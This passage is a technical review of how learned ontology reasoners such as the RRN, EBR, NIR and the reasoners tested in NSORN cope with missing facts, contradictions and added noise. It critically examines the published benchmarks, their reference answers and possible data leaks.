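Unrecorded facts distort rankings as well. Moon and colleagues give the example of a program that has to name a place in Quebec, where the deleted answer is the town of Rosemère. The program ranks it 146th. The knowledge graph records that 137 of the places above it are also in Quebec, and the usual procedure removes these, which moves Rosemère up to 9th. Seven of the eight places still ahead of it are also in Quebec, but the graph doesn't record this. Removing them too would move Rosemère up to 2nd. A standard score is the reciprocal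 of the rank, so the program gets 1/9 instead of the 1/2 it would get if the graph recorded those seven facts.

The gap in the score differs between programs. A program that is good at finding unrecorded facts ranks more of them above the deleted fact and so loses more points. Moon and colleagues therefore look for measures that keep programs in the same order whether or not the missing facts are known.

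Another approach is to model the gaps directly. Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, estimate two probabilities for each triple: p, that it is true, and ρ, that the knowledge base would record it if it were. If the triple is absent, the probability that it is true anyway is

p(1 − ρ) / (1 − pρ).

Suppose p is 0.6 for some citizenship. For a famous scientist whose citizenships the knowledge base almost always records, ρ might be 0.9. The formula then gives 0.13, so the absence is strong evidence that the triple is false. For an obscure person with ρ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.55, so the absence hardly matters. The RRN's local closed-world training did not distinguish between these two cases.

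Shihab and colleagues also ran a removal test in which they hid true triples before training, then had the program rank them among false triples with the same relation. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines hits and false alarms at every cut-off and is 1 for a perfect ranking. Using p alone, the program scored 0.722. Taking ρ into account raised this to 0.805, and adding a small model trained to imitate a language model's judgments of plausibility raised it to 0.863. Part of the last gain may come from hidden facts that the language model had read during its own training.

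They also checked whether the program's probabilities were accurate, so that about 80% of the triples it rates at 0.8 are true. On one dataset, the average error was 1.8 percentage points with the standard candidates and 3.6 with plausible near-misses. The larger error is still small, but it confirms that results on easy false triples can be too optimistic. From the data, such a model can learn only how often triples are both true and recorded, which is the product pρ. It therefore can't distinguish a likely fact that editors seldom record from an unlikely one that they would usually record if it were true. Shihab and colleagues accordingly say that their results concern deliberately hidden facts and don't show which facts are missing from real knowledge bases.

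### Whether guesses respect the ontology

A guess can be wrong in a way that requires no outside information to detect. If Mary's location is missing and the sample states that the apple she holds is in the kitchen, the ontology rules out the garden. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, ask whether programs that predict missing statements make use of such information. They sort candidate statements into those that the knowledge base entails, those that contradict it, and those that it leaves undetermined, and they define four increasingly strict requirements for a program's scores:

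- **Discrimination:** every entailed statement scores higher than every contradictory one.
- **Logical admissibility:** every contradictory statement scores lower than every entailed or undetermined one.
- **Monotonic logical faithfulness:** contradictory statements score lowest, undetermined ones come next, and entailed ones score highest.
- **Probabilistic logical faithfulness:** a statement scores higher than another whenever it is true in a larger share of the knowledge base's models, in the logical sense of situations that fit all the facts and rules.

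In their example, Alice is a PhD student, every PhD student is a student, and no student is a professor. These statements entail that Alice is a student, contradict that she is a professor, and leave undetermined whether she is a teaching assistant. If Alice is the only individual and these are the only four classes, there are two models, one in which she is a teaching assistant and one in which she isn't. The share of models in which Alice belongs to a class is therefore 1 for "student", 0 for "professor" and 1/2 for "teaching assistant".

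These shares measure how much the logic leaves open, not how likely a statement is. If the vocabulary included astronauts, "Alice is an astronaut" would also get 1/2. When nothing in the data distinguishes the kitchen from the garden, a program could satisfy all four requirements and still do no better than chance at telling which one Mary is in. These criteria can't replace a removal test, but they can be used to find errors that a hit rate misses.

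Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested seven embedding models on an ontology about pizza and on part of the Gene Ontology, which classifies what genes do. They did not test the RRN, and the candidates were general statements, such as "every C is a D", rather than facts about individuals. None of the models met the criteria throughout. TransE was the best at ranking simple subclass statements about pizza, but given an undetermined statement and a contradictory one, it failed to score the undetermined one higher in 61% of cases, whereas guessing would fail in about half.

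A model fails these criteria if it misplaces even one statement, and some of the averages look better. In the same pizza test, between 94% and 99% of the models' top ten suggestions were free of contradictions. Box2EL, which represents classes as boxes, misordered undetermined and contradictory statements in 60% of pairs about pizza but only 25% of pairs in the Gene Ontology.

Mashkova and Hoehndorf also varied the false examples used in training. They trained three models on four kinds of statement, once with random alterations and once with statements that contradict the ontology. In all 12 cases, training with contradictions led to fewer errors in the order of the three groups, by up to 13 percentage points, but ranking accuracy fell in 6 of them. For DBpedia and Claros, Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz instead discarded every altered triple that caused a contradiction. The symbolic reasoner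 that found those triples could have supplied them as training examples.

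## Can a learned reasoner settle a fact and its negation?

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz ran a second corruption test on the same trained networks. In each test sample (500 each for DBpedia and Claros), they picked a stated fact at random and added its negation, so a sample that stated "Mary is in the kitchen" would also state "Mary is not in the kitchen". They report that the RRN resolved 88.4% of these conflicts correctly on DBpedia and 96.2% on Claros.

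The network always picks one of the two statements, because their probabilities add up to 1. Random guessing would resolve half of the conflicts correctly.

### What counts as correct

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz don't define "correctly", but they presumably mean that the network accepted the original fact and rejected the added negation. If one source says Mary is in the kitchen and another says she isn't, the two statements alone don't show which is right. Testers know only because they made up the negation themselves. In a real knowledge base, the negation could easily be the true statement, since an editor who adds "Mary is not in the kitchen" may have just looked and found the kitchen empty.

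The original triples are not always true either. For example, DBpedia lists Baghdad as the occupation of the physician Ibn al-Tilmidh. If the test had included that triple, a network that correctly rejected it would have lost a point.

A bigger problem is that the original was the positive statement in all 500 cases, because DBpedia and Claros contain no negated facts. A program that deletes every negated fact would therefore score 100% on both datasets, as would one that always keeps the older of two conflicting statements. Neither program uses any evidence, yet both beat the RRN, and a programmer could add either to an ordinary symbolic reasoner as a preprocessing step in a few minutes. By contrast, the cautious repair semantics AR and IAR would score badly. They would normally accept neither statement, even when other facts entail the original, because some repairs keep the negation and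 drop enough of those facts to stay consistent.

### What the other facts could contribute

If a reasoner can't tell from a fact and its negation alone which is true, it has to rely on the surrounding facts. These might entail the original fact or only make it likely.

Entailment can't have helped much on Claros. In their preprint, Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz break down the Claros test data by relation. Thirty relations have stated facts, and for 27 of them the symbolic reasoner never inferred a single new triple. Those 27 account for about 92% of the stated facts. One of them, "has type", accounts for a third on its own. If no rule ever produces a "has type" triple, the rest of the sample almost certainly doesn't entail the one in dispute. (Some samples are much larger than others, so the share among the 500 chosen facts may have been different.)

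That leaves statistical clues, and the deletion test gives an idea of how far they go. It shows how often the network accepts a true triple when it receives neither the triple nor its negation. The published figures can be lined up like this:

| What the network receives about a true triple | Accepted, DBpedia | Accepted, Claros |
|---|---|---|
| Neither statement | 33.8% | 38.4% |
| The positive statement only | 99.8% | 99.9% |
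| Both statements | 88.4% | 96.2% |
| The negation only | not reported | not reported |

The first row includes only facts that the rest of the sample doesn't entail, while the others include any stated fact. This difference in coverage can't explain much of the gap between the figures, at least on Claros. Even if the network had recovered every fact in the three inferable relations, the first figure would rise only to about 43%.

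The positive statement must have had a much larger effect than its negation, because the network kept far more than a third of the originals. It would have kept roughly a third, as in the first row, if the two statements had cancelled out and the outcome had depended only on the surrounding facts.

The negation did have some effect, though. On DBpedia, the RRN rejected 58 of the 500 originals, whereas it would have rejected about one without the negation. On Claros, it rejected 19 instead of about one at most. The RRN therefore did not behave exactly like the program that deletes negations.

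One would expect the training to produce a strong preference for positive statements. The DBpedia training samples contain about 3.2 million stated relations, and the correct answer for every one of them was "true". The network therefore had no examples from which to learn when a stated fact is false.

### How the network processed a negation

It is unclear how the added negation affected the network internally. The RRN needs separate update parameters for negated relations such as "is not in", but the journal article's table of datasets lists no negated facts for DBpedia or Claros that could have trained them. During training, the networks received false triples only as queries, not as input facts.

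Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz define update parameters for every relation, "possibly negated", that appears in the knowledge base. Read literally, this means that the DBpedia and Claros networks had no parameters for negated relations, so the program had no means of processing the added fact. In practice, one of several things could have happened:

- **The program skipped the negation.** The network would then have kept about 99.8% of the originals on DBpedia, which doesn't fit the result of 88.4%.
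- **The parameters existed but still had their random starting values.** Reading the negation would then have pushed the vectors for Mary and the kitchen in an arbitrary direction. Usually this would leave the answer unchanged, and sometimes it would flip it. This fits both results, but it would mean that the test measured how well the network withstands a random disturbance.
- **The parameters existed and training shrank them.** Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz added a penalty on the size of all parameters to the error measure. Parameters that no training fact ever used would be subject only to this penalty, which should drive them towards zero. With every matrix at zero, the candidate change is zero too, and the vectors stay as they were. The result would be the same as skipping the negation.
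- **The program handled negations in some other way,** for example by adapting the parameters of the positive relation. Extra training on negated facts is less likely, because Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz write that they examined the models they had already trained.

The network's code would settle this, but the article's appendix on data availability lists only the datasets and the programs that generated the two toy datasets, so the paper leaves the question open.

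Contradictory class memberships would have raised a different problem. The RRN has only one entry per class for each individual, so it can't record both that Alex is a man and that Alex is not. Given both facts, the formal definition, read from top to bottom, sets the entry to 1 ("is a man"), so the network never receives the negation. The test didn't include this case because DBpedia and Claros contain no stated class memberships.

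Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz trained a network that could handle negated facts. Their UMLS samples contain an average of 44 negated relations and 28 positive ones, and the network trained on them classified 99.7% of these stated relations correctly. Treating every stated relation as true would have given about 39%. However, they ran the corruption tests only on DBpedia and Claros, not on UMLS.

The UMLS data would not have been ideal either. A program generated its facts at random, so the surrounding facts offer few statistical clues and there would often be no good reason to prefer a fact or its negation. Testing on this data could still have shown whether a network trained on many positive and negated statements also favours the positive one.

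### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest control to add is the row missing from the table, in which the tester deletes "Mary is in the kitchen", adds "Mary is not in the kitchen", and asks where she is. If the network still accepts about 34% of the deleted DBpedia facts, the negation had no effect. If that share drops to almost zero, the network can use negations. All four rows should use the same triples. It would also help to report probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers, because the published test counts a fact that falls from 0.99 to 0.55 as a success, just like one that stays at 0.99.

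A mirror test reverses the roles. The tester picks a false triple, such as "Mary is in the garden", states its negation as a true fact, and then adds the false triple itself. The correct answer is now to reject the positive statement. The program that deletes negations scores 100% on the original test and 0% on the mirror test, for an average of 50%. Any other rule that always favours one kind of statement also averages 50%, so the average of the two scores is much more informative than either alone. The false triples have to be plausible, because a network's rejection of "Mary is in the apple" would tell the tester little.

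The tester can also vary the evidence. Suppose Mary is holding an apple and a cup, and the facts place both in the kitchen. The tester runs the conflict about Mary's location with and without those two facts. A network that weighs evidence should answer that she is in the kitchen less often without them, while the answers of a network that simply favors positive statements should hardly change.

The order of the facts needs checking too, because the program reads them in arbitrary order and rescales the vector after each one, which shrinks what earlier facts contributed. As a simplified example, suppose the first entry of Mary's vector holds the evidence that she is in the kitchen, the second holds the evidence that she isn't, and the third holds everything else. Each statement adds 1 to its own entry.

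1. Mary's vector starts as (0, 0, 1).
2. The positive statement makes it (1, 0, 1), which rescales to (0.71, 0, 0.71).
3. The negation makes it (0.71, 1, 0.71), which rescales to (0.50, 0.71, 0.50).

The evidence against the kitchen is now larger only because the negation came second, and reversing the order would make the evidence for it larger. A real network could learn to compensate for this, but only if its training included conflicts, which these networks' training did not. A tester should therefore try the negation first, last and in random positions. Repeating each run with new random starting vectors would also show whether the network rejects the same 58 originals every time. If the rejected originals keep changing, the rejections probably have little to do with the evidence.

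The next table gives rough predictions for DBpedia under four explanations. Only the first column of figures can be compared with a published result, which is 88.4%.

| Explanation | True positive kept, both statements present | True positive accepted, negation only | False positive rejected in the mirror test | Do supporting facts matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program skips the negation | 99.8% | about 34% | about 0% | hardly |
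| The negation is a random disturbance | could be 88.4% | roughly 34% | about 12%, perhaps more | a little |
| The statements cancel and other facts decide | about 34% | near 0% | about 99% for easy false triples | a lot |
| The network weighs all the evidence but favours positives | could be 88.4% | near 0% | well above 12% | a lot |

The published result counts against the first and third explanations, but it can't distinguish between the second and fourth, which matter most for whether the RRN can settle conflicts. The 12% in the mirror column depends on the assumption that a disturbance flips false statements as often as true ones. False statements may flip more easily because fewer other facts agree with them, so the mirror test works best together with the negation-only control.

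The difference between the datasets slightly favours a disturbance. The network rejected 58 originals on DBpedia and 19 on Claros, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the surrounding facts were almost equally useful on both datasets in the deletion test, so if they had decided most of the conflicts, the two conflict scores would probably be closer. The evidence is weak because the two networks also differ in their relations and in the length of their vectors.

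### Conflicts without a stated negation

A fact beside its own negation is the easiest kind of conflict to find, because a program can look for such pairs without using the ontology. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz point out that most knowledge bases in practice consist of positive facts only. A knowledge base like that can't contain such a pair. Any conflict in DBpedia or Claros, the RRN's two real-world datasets, depends on a constraint, just as placing Mary in both the kitchen and the bedroom is a conflict only if a person can't be in two rooms at once. The test therefore measured how the RRN handles a type of conflict that doesn't occur naturally in either dataset.

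There is little reason to expect similar scores when the conflict comes from a constraint. Deleting negations would not help, because the conflicting statements contain none. The network has trained parameters for both statements, so the false one would have its full effect on the vectors. The network can also accept both statements, because they are separate queries. A tester could measure this by adding false facts that contain no negation but break a constraint, such as one that makes two classes mutually exclusive, and counting how often the network both accepts the true fact and rejects the false one.

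Claros seems to have contained many such conflicts before anyone tampered with it. In OWL, the class Nothing has no members by definition, so a reasoner that derives a member of it has found a contradiction. The breakdown in the preprint by Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz lists 32,541 inferred members of Nothing and 32,549 inferred physical things among the 100,000 individuals in the Claros test samples. The two numbers are so close that nearly all of these contradictions may come from a single constraint on physical things, such as a rule that nothing can be both a physical thing and a conceptual object.

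The symbolic reasoner that prepared the data evidently kept going after finding these contradictions, as simple rule-applying programs do. The RRN learned to imitate it, and its accuracy on membership of Nothing was 100% to three decimal places. So it can reproduce this sign of a contradiction when its training data includes it. This is useful but doesn't settle the conflict, because the network still classifies an individual that belongs to Nothing as a physical thing and doesn't indicate which of the facts about it is false.

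It also means that the "clean" Claros data violated the consistency assumption in Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's statement of the reasoning problem. A classical reasoner such as Pellet would have stopped on the affected samples before anyone added a negation.

### The case for the result

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz argue that conflicts are unavoidable in practice, and that the RRN still works when there is one, while many reasoning methods don't. In *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, they repeat the conclusion that the network can "effectively resolve conflicts" but don't give the test results.

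Part of this argument holds regardless of what the negation did inside the network. If a tester adds one negated fact to a DBpedia sample, a full classical reasoner can no longer answer any query about any of the 200 individuals. The RRN kept answering, and as in the deletion test, none of its overall accuracies fell by more than 0.9. This is an advantage for someone choosing between the RRN and a reasoner that stops.

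The overall accuracies are weaker evidence about conclusions that depend on the disputed fact. A Claros test sample has on average about 21,600 queries about inferable relations, so the reported limit of 0.9% corresponds to about 194 queries. The symbolic reasoner inferred about 28 true relations for each stated one. The network could therefore have lost every conclusion that followed from a typical disputed fact without exceeding the limit. The conflict score would not reflect the mistake either if the network kept Mary in the kitchen but no longer placed her apple there. A better test would query the consequences of each disputed fact separately.

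Comparing the RRN with a reasoner that stops also favors the RRN. A symbolic program that deletes negated facts would keep answering too, would resolve all the planted conflicts "correctly", and would lose no accuracy elsewhere. The RRN would have an advantage over that program only if it can sometimes identify the negation as the true statement, and the published test contains no such cases.

Users who know which statement to trust can't pass that knowledge on to the network. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz acknowledge in the preprint that the RRN can't handle uncertain facts without a change to its design. If "Mary is in the kitchen" is a guess and "Mary is not in the kitchen" comes from someone standing in the room, the network receives both as plain facts. A symbolic reasoner with priorities between facts would keep the second.

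## How do learned and symbolic reasoners fare as the damage grows?

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz changed one fact per sample, leaving more than 99% of the facts intact. Other researchers have done far more damage, in some cases deleting three quarters of the facts or adding as many false facts as there were true ones. They mostly report that learned reasoners cope better than symbolic ones. How far this finding holds depends on which symbolic program they used for comparison and where they got the correct answers.

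### Errors that change the conclusions and errors that don't

In *Deep learning for noise-tolerant RDFS reasoning* (2019), the full article behind their shorter "Reflections" paper, Makni and Hendler varied the kind of damage rather than the amount. They used RDF Schema (RDFS), a simple ontology language whose rules mostly concern types, such as "every student is a person" or "whoever writes a publication is a person".

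Their network treats reasoning as translation. Makni, Abdelaziz and Hendler (2020), in *Explainable Deep RDFS Reasoner*, describe the steps:

1. Split the data into small graphs, each containing what is stated about one thing, such as a student.
2. For each relation, draw a grid with a row and a column for every item, and mark the cells where the relation links two items.
3. Give every distinct grid an ID number. This number is a "graph word".
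4. Write the graph as a sequence of graph words, one per relation, always in the same order.
5. Do the same for the conclusions that Jena, a symbolic rule engine, draws from the graph.
6. Train a translation network to turn the first sequence into the second.

Row numbering restarts in each graph, so two students who each take three courses can produce the same word for "takes course". The network receives each word as a vector, and similar grids have similar vectors. When a damaged graph contains a grid that wasn't in the training data, the network can still process it like the grids it resembles.

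On undamaged data, Makni and Hendler report an accuracy of 97% on LUBM1, an artificial dataset about a university, and 87.76% on part of DBpedia. They then made five damaged versions of the university data, each with one kind of swap:

| True type or relation | Replaced with | Effect on Jena's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| teaching assistant | research assistant | none, since both are persons |
| graduate student | university | the student becomes an organisation |
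| course | graduate course | none, by their classification |
| is an author of a publication | is a teaching assistant of | both ends of the link get wrong types |
| has as advisor | works for | no false conclusions, but some true ones may disappear |

They call an error "propagable" if it changes the conclusions and "non-propagable" otherwise. They classify the last swap as non-propagable, although they acknowledge that it removes what "has as advisor" implied about the types of the two people.

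A reviewer of a later draft of *Deep learning for noise-tolerant RDFS reasoning* pointed out that this also depends on the rules. If the university's ontology said that teaching assistants must have a teaching contract, the first swap would change the conclusions too.

The correct answer was whatever Jena infers from the intact graph, so Jena's own score is determined before the test is run. Jena gets a damaged graph wrong if the error changes the conclusions and right otherwise. In one comparison the network scored 99% and Jena 0%, and Makni and Hendler say that the zero is by design. Errors that leave the conclusions unchanged get less attention, but Dagmar Gromann, who reviewed the first version of Makni and Hendler's article, noted that Jena did better than the network on them.

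The network did better when a graduate student was labelled a university than when a course was labelled a graduate course, even though only the first error leads Jena to false conclusions. Makni and Hendler's explanation is that a university that takes courses resembles only students in the training data, so the network infers that it is a person. A course mislabelled as a graduate course looks like any other graduate course, so there is no sign of the error. If this explanation is right, the network handles implausible errors better than plausible ones.

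The 99% is also hard to judge without a simpler learned program to compare it with. Peter Bloem, another reviewer of the first version, recommended rejecting the article for this reason. He asked whether a simple link predictor would score much lower than the network, which got 93% of graphs entirely right in one of its tests. The later reviewer suggested a type predictor, which guesses what something is from its links. In the draft's one example of an inference graph, 11 of the 12 conclusions were about types, so a program that predicted only types, but did so perfectly, would have found 91.7% of the conclusions.

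Makni and Hendler replied that link predictors don't suit this task, partly because some relations appear only in the conclusions and so are never in a link predictor's input. That is a fair reason to expect little from a link predictor, but it doesn't rule out a type predictor. Their follow-up with Abdelaziz, in which a network justifies conclusions, shows how accurate a model can be using frequency alone. The full network gave the right justification 95.93% of the time, but a naive version given only the conclusion, without the graph, was still right about 73% of the time. Most people in the data are students, so "because this is a student" is usually correct.

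### Symbolic programs that keep working

Kamdem Teyou and colleagues tested a learned reasoner called EBR (Embedding-Based Reasoner) against six symbolic programs. EBR's task is to list every individual that fits a description, such as "holds some fruit".

EBR starts with a link predictor called ComplEx, which has a vector of complex numbers for each individual, class and relation. The score of a triple with subject x, relation r and object y is

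φ(x, r, y) = σ(Re⟨**x**, **r**, **ȳ**⟩).

To calculate the score, the program multiplies the three vectors entry by entry, using the complex conjugate of the object's vector, and adds up the results. It keeps the real part of the sum and uses σ to turn it into a number between 0 and 1. Complex numbers let the score depend on direction. Suppose each vector has a single entry, with Mary = 1, the apple = i and "holds" = i. For "Mary holds the apple" the product is 1 × i × (−i) = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. For "the apple holds Mary" it is i × i × 1 = −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27.

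EBR counts a triple as true if its score reaches a threshold, then combines the results with ordinary set operations. To find everyone who holds some fruit, it takes the "holds" triples it accepts and keeps the subjects whose object it accepts as a fruit. "And" becomes an intersection and "or" a union. "Not a fruit" becomes everything that EBR doesn't accept as a fruit, which is a closed-world reading.

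EBR ignores a stated triple that falls below the threshold, so it can reject a false fact, which Pellet can't do. On clean data, EBR matched the reference answers almost perfectly on the four datasets for which Kamdem Teyou and colleagues give detailed results. To do that, it has to accept nearly all the true triples it was trained on and hardly any others. But if it fits a damaged dataset just as closely, it will accept the false triples in it and reject the true ones that are missing.

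The researchers added random false axioms amounting to 1% and 2% of the data for three of the larger datasets and between 10% and 80% for smaller ones. Pellet and the three reasoners like it failed on most of the damaged datasets. Two simpler symbolic checkers kept working, the Fast Instance Checker, which is part of the DL-Learner toolkit, and a lightweight variant called the Structural reasoner.

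Kamdem Teyou and colleagues report that EBR gave the most accurate lists on most datasets, and that the Fast Instance Checker was slightly better on one about people and places in the Bible. They also tested the reasoner as an aid to concept learners. Given some individuals that belong to a group and some that don't, a concept learner searches for a description that separates them, using the reasoner to check which individuals fit each candidate description. The next table shows the F1 scores of four concept learners with 10% inconsistency in the data. The Carcinogenesis dataset is about chemical compounds, and the Vicodi dataset is about European history.

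| Dataset | Concept learner | Pellet | EBR | Fast Instance Checker | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | OCEL | failed | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Carcinogenesis | CELOE | failed | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Carcinogenesis | EvoLearner | failed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Carcinogenesis | CLIP | failed | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Vicodi | OCEL | failed | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Vicodi | CELOE | failed | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
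| Vicodi | EvoLearner | failed | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Vicodi | CLIP | failed | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

EBR's advantage looks overwhelming when it is compared only with Pellet. Its F1 lead over the Fast Instance Checker is just 0.01 to 0.07 on Carcinogenesis. On Vicodi, each of these two programs wins with two of the four learners, and the average is 0.49 for the Fast Instance Checker and about 0.46 for EBR. The paper doesn't specify which reasoner the researchers used to check which individuals fit the finished descriptions when calculating F1, which could matter for differences this small.

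The Fast Instance Checker was also at least as fast as EBR on all six datasets. On Carcinogenesis, it averaged 5.0 seconds per query and EBR averaged 10.3, not counting EBR's training time. So the experiment is good evidence against using a full classical reasoner on contradictory data, but much weaker evidence that its replacement has to be learned.

Two of the datasets, Mutagenesis and Family, stayed free of contradictions even after the researchers added false axioms. EBR did best on these as well. This is arguably more interesting than Pellet's failure, because repairs and consistency checks can't help with wrong facts that cause no conflict.

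### Deleting up to three quarters of the facts

In a second series of tests, Kamdem Teyou and colleagues deleted axioms at random. All the reasoners got worse as more data disappeared, and EBR matched or beat the others in most cases, particularly at high levels of damage. The researchers didn't track which facts they had removed, so, as they point out, a query may have nothing to do with the missing ones. This is why some scores stayed level or rose as the damage increased.

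If the answer to a query depends on k facts and the tester deletes a share f of all facts at random, the chance that all k survive is about (1 − f)ᵏ. With k = 3 and f = 0.1, this is 0.9³, or 73%, so nearly three quarters of such queries don't test how the reasoner handles gaps. With f = 0.75, it is 0.25³, or under 2%. Averages over all queries are therefore least informative about handling gaps when the damage is light. In their conclusion, the researchers write that EBR can still recover the full set of individuals when assertions are missing. To support that, they would need to show results for the queries that had lost a fact.

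In *NIR*, Kouagou, Saha and colleagues (2026) deleted much more, keeping 75%, 50% or 25% of the stated facts and leaving the ontology alone. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on EBR. NIR is a family of four networks that do the same job as EBR, estimating the probability that an individual fits a description. Three of them process the description as text split into short chunks and combine the result with the individual's vector. One of these is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other two, a GRU and an LSTM, are older designs that process the text in order.

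The fourth, called Compositional, has a small network for each logical operation and assembles these networks to match the structure of the description. It starts from a vector for each basic class. The vector for "eel", for example, is a blend of the vectors of all the eels that Pellet lists.

The correct answers came from Pellet on the complete knowledge base. The score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of individuals on both the correct list and the network's list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If eight animals fit a description and the network returns those eight and two others, it scores 8/10 = 0.8. These are the scores before any deletions, with EBR for comparison:

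| Dataset | Compositional | Transformer | GRU | LSTM | EBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Bible | 0.978 | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.043 |
| Nctrer | 0.972 | 0.912 | 0.905 | 0.845 | 0.003 |
| Suramin | 0.947 | 0.875 | 0.770 | 0.691 | 0.409 |
| Family | 0.909 | 0.939 | 0.785 | 0.698 | 0.401 |
| Lymphography | 0.921 | 0.986 | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.983 |
| Carcinogenesis | 0.871 | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.802 | unfinished |
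| Mutagenesis | 0.888 | 0.897 | 0.919 | 0.825 | unfinished |
| Animals | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.841 | 0.198 |

Pellet would score 1.000 throughout because it is being compared with itself. The networks therefore start with lower scores, and a network can overtake Pellet only if the deletions reduce Pellet's score more than the network's.

Kouagou and colleagues found that the networks that read descriptions as text, especially the transformer, matched or beat Pellet on Semantic Bible, Nctrer and Suramin once facts were missing. Every method declined more sharply on Family, Lymphography and Carcinogenesis. The Compositional network's results stayed close to Pellet's on all the datasets, and the researchers recommend the transformer instead when data may be incomplete.

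The Compositional network shares Pellet's weakness because it builds its vector for each class from the members Pellet finds. The Animals data contains a single eel. If a tester deletes the fact that it is an eel, Pellet returns an empty list, and the network has nothing from which to build its vector for "eel". Every description that mentions eels then starts from a bad vector, however well the later steps work. The transformer can still go wrong, but it doesn't need Pellet's list because it learned to read the word "eel" during training.

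Kouagou and colleagues don't say in the main text whether they retrained the networks and the individuals' vectors after each round of deletions. If either came from the complete data, the transformer would already have had access to the deleted facts, and a good score would be much less impressive because it would partly reflect memory.

The Animals data offers a simple way to check for leaks of deleted facts. It has 20 animals and states only each one's species. Everything else, such as having gills or feathers, follows from the ontology. If a tester deletes an animal's species, nothing about that animal is left, and no method could do better than guessing unless it had seen the deleted fact. A high score on those animals would therefore be a sign of a leak.

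A network like this can also go wrong when no facts are missing, because of how a description is written. Kouagou and colleagues asked the transformer whether the eel in the Animals knowledge base fits the description "not an eel". It gave a probability of 0.288 with brackets around the description and 0.713 without them. The two versions mean the same thing, but at a cut-off of 50% the version without brackets wrongly classifies the eel as "not an eel".

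The EBR column shows why results from a single paper need caution. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues reported perfect scores for EBR on the clean Family and Semantic Bible data. In the new test, it scored 0.401 and 0.043 on undamaged datasets with the same names, and it hadn't finished on the two largest datasets after 96 hours. Kouagou and colleagues suggest that EBR depends heavily on the quality of its vectors and struggles with complicated descriptions. The queries were also different, and the reference answers came from Pellet rather than the Fast Instance Checker. Whichever of these matters most, such a large drop between test set-ups on undamaged data is a more basic problem than any lack of robustness.

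### As many false facts as true ones

Loesch, Singh and colleagues, in *NSORN*, set out to build a reusable benchmark for noisy data. They used an ontology about families, one about universities (OWL2Bench) and two versions of one about pizzas, and they added three kinds of false facts:

- **Random noise** replaces the subject or object of an existing triple with a random individual.
- **Statistical noise** makes the same kind of change, but picks the replacement that a trained network considers least likely.
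- **Logical noise** breaks the ontology's constraints, for example by listing a woman as a man as well, or by giving a partner to a person when only marriages can have partners.

The partner example is a contradiction only if the ontology also rules out anything being both a person and a marriage. The categories can overlap because Loesch and colleagues didn't require the statistical noise to satisfy the constraints.

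At the highest level, "100% noise", there were as many added facts as original ones. Only the test data contained noise. Pellet computed the correct answers from the clean ontology.

The test covered three learned reasoners. OWL2Vec\* follows random paths through the ontology and learns vectors from them as if they were sentences. Box2EL represents classes as boxes. R-GCN calculates an individual's vector from those of its neighbours in the graph, with separate parameters for each relation. Each reasoner ranked possible answers, and its score was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the correct ones.

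| Task | Reasoner | No noise | 100% random | 100% statistical | 100% logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, class membership | OWL2Vec\* | 0.562 | 0.381 | 0.166 | 0.417 |
| Family, class membership | Box2EL | 0.299 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.208 |
| Family, class membership | R-GCN | 0.323 | 0.362 | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| OWL2Bench, relations | OWL2Vec\* | 0.701 | 0.361 | 0.276 | 0.661 |
| OWL2Bench, relations | Box2EL | 0.216 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
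| OWL2Bench, relations | R-GCN | 0.435 | 0.440 | 0.467 | 0.150 |

Loesch and colleagues conclude that R-GCN is consistently the most robust of the three. On Family membership, its score stayed level but started low. Without noise, it ranked the correct class first in only 5.4% of cases, though the class was nearly always in its top five. OWL2Vec\* lost about a quarter of its score to logical noise but still scored higher than R-GCN.

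The relations in OWL2Bench don't fit the conclusion. Logical noise cost R-GCN about two thirds of its score there and hardly affected OWL2Vec\*.

R-GCN did best with statistical noise, but it had an unusual advantage there because another R-GCN generated the noise. The false facts were therefore ones that an R-GCN had already scored as very unlikely. A fairer comparison would generate the errors with a method that isn't being tested. One of the journal's reviewers also thought that this noise was too easy. Loesch and colleagues replied that the generated triples keep some "structural and relational plausibility", and that this explains why a few scores went up. It's not obvious how that fits with choosing the least likely triples.

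A more serious puzzle is that the scores of OWL2Vec\* and Box2EL fall steeply. Both learn their vectors in training, and the noise is only in the test data, so it shouldn't change how either ranks a true answer.

One explanation is that the false triples became test questions themselves, with the false individual counted as the correct answer. The published scores make it possible to check this. Let h be the share of original questions for which the correct answer is in the top ten, and suppose that the reasoner never puts a false answer there. If 25% noise adds x false questions for each original one, then n times as much noise should give a score of

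h / (1 + nx).

The 25% score determines x, and the formula then predicts the other three scores. The next table shows these predictions for OWL2Vec\* on class membership, in one test with statistical noise and one with logical noise.

| Noise | Family, statistical: published | Predicted | Pizza (100 individuals), logical: published | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | (sets h) | 0.980 | (sets h) |
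| 25% | 0.621 | (sets x) | 0.325 | (sets x) |
| 50% | 0.449 | 0.450 | 0.194 | 0.195 |
| 75% | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| 100% | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

The fit is very close, though looser for random noise, where a false answer would sometimes reach the top ten by chance. So OWL2Vec\* probably answered the original questions just as well as before, and its average fell because it ranked the false triples low, as a robust reasoner should.

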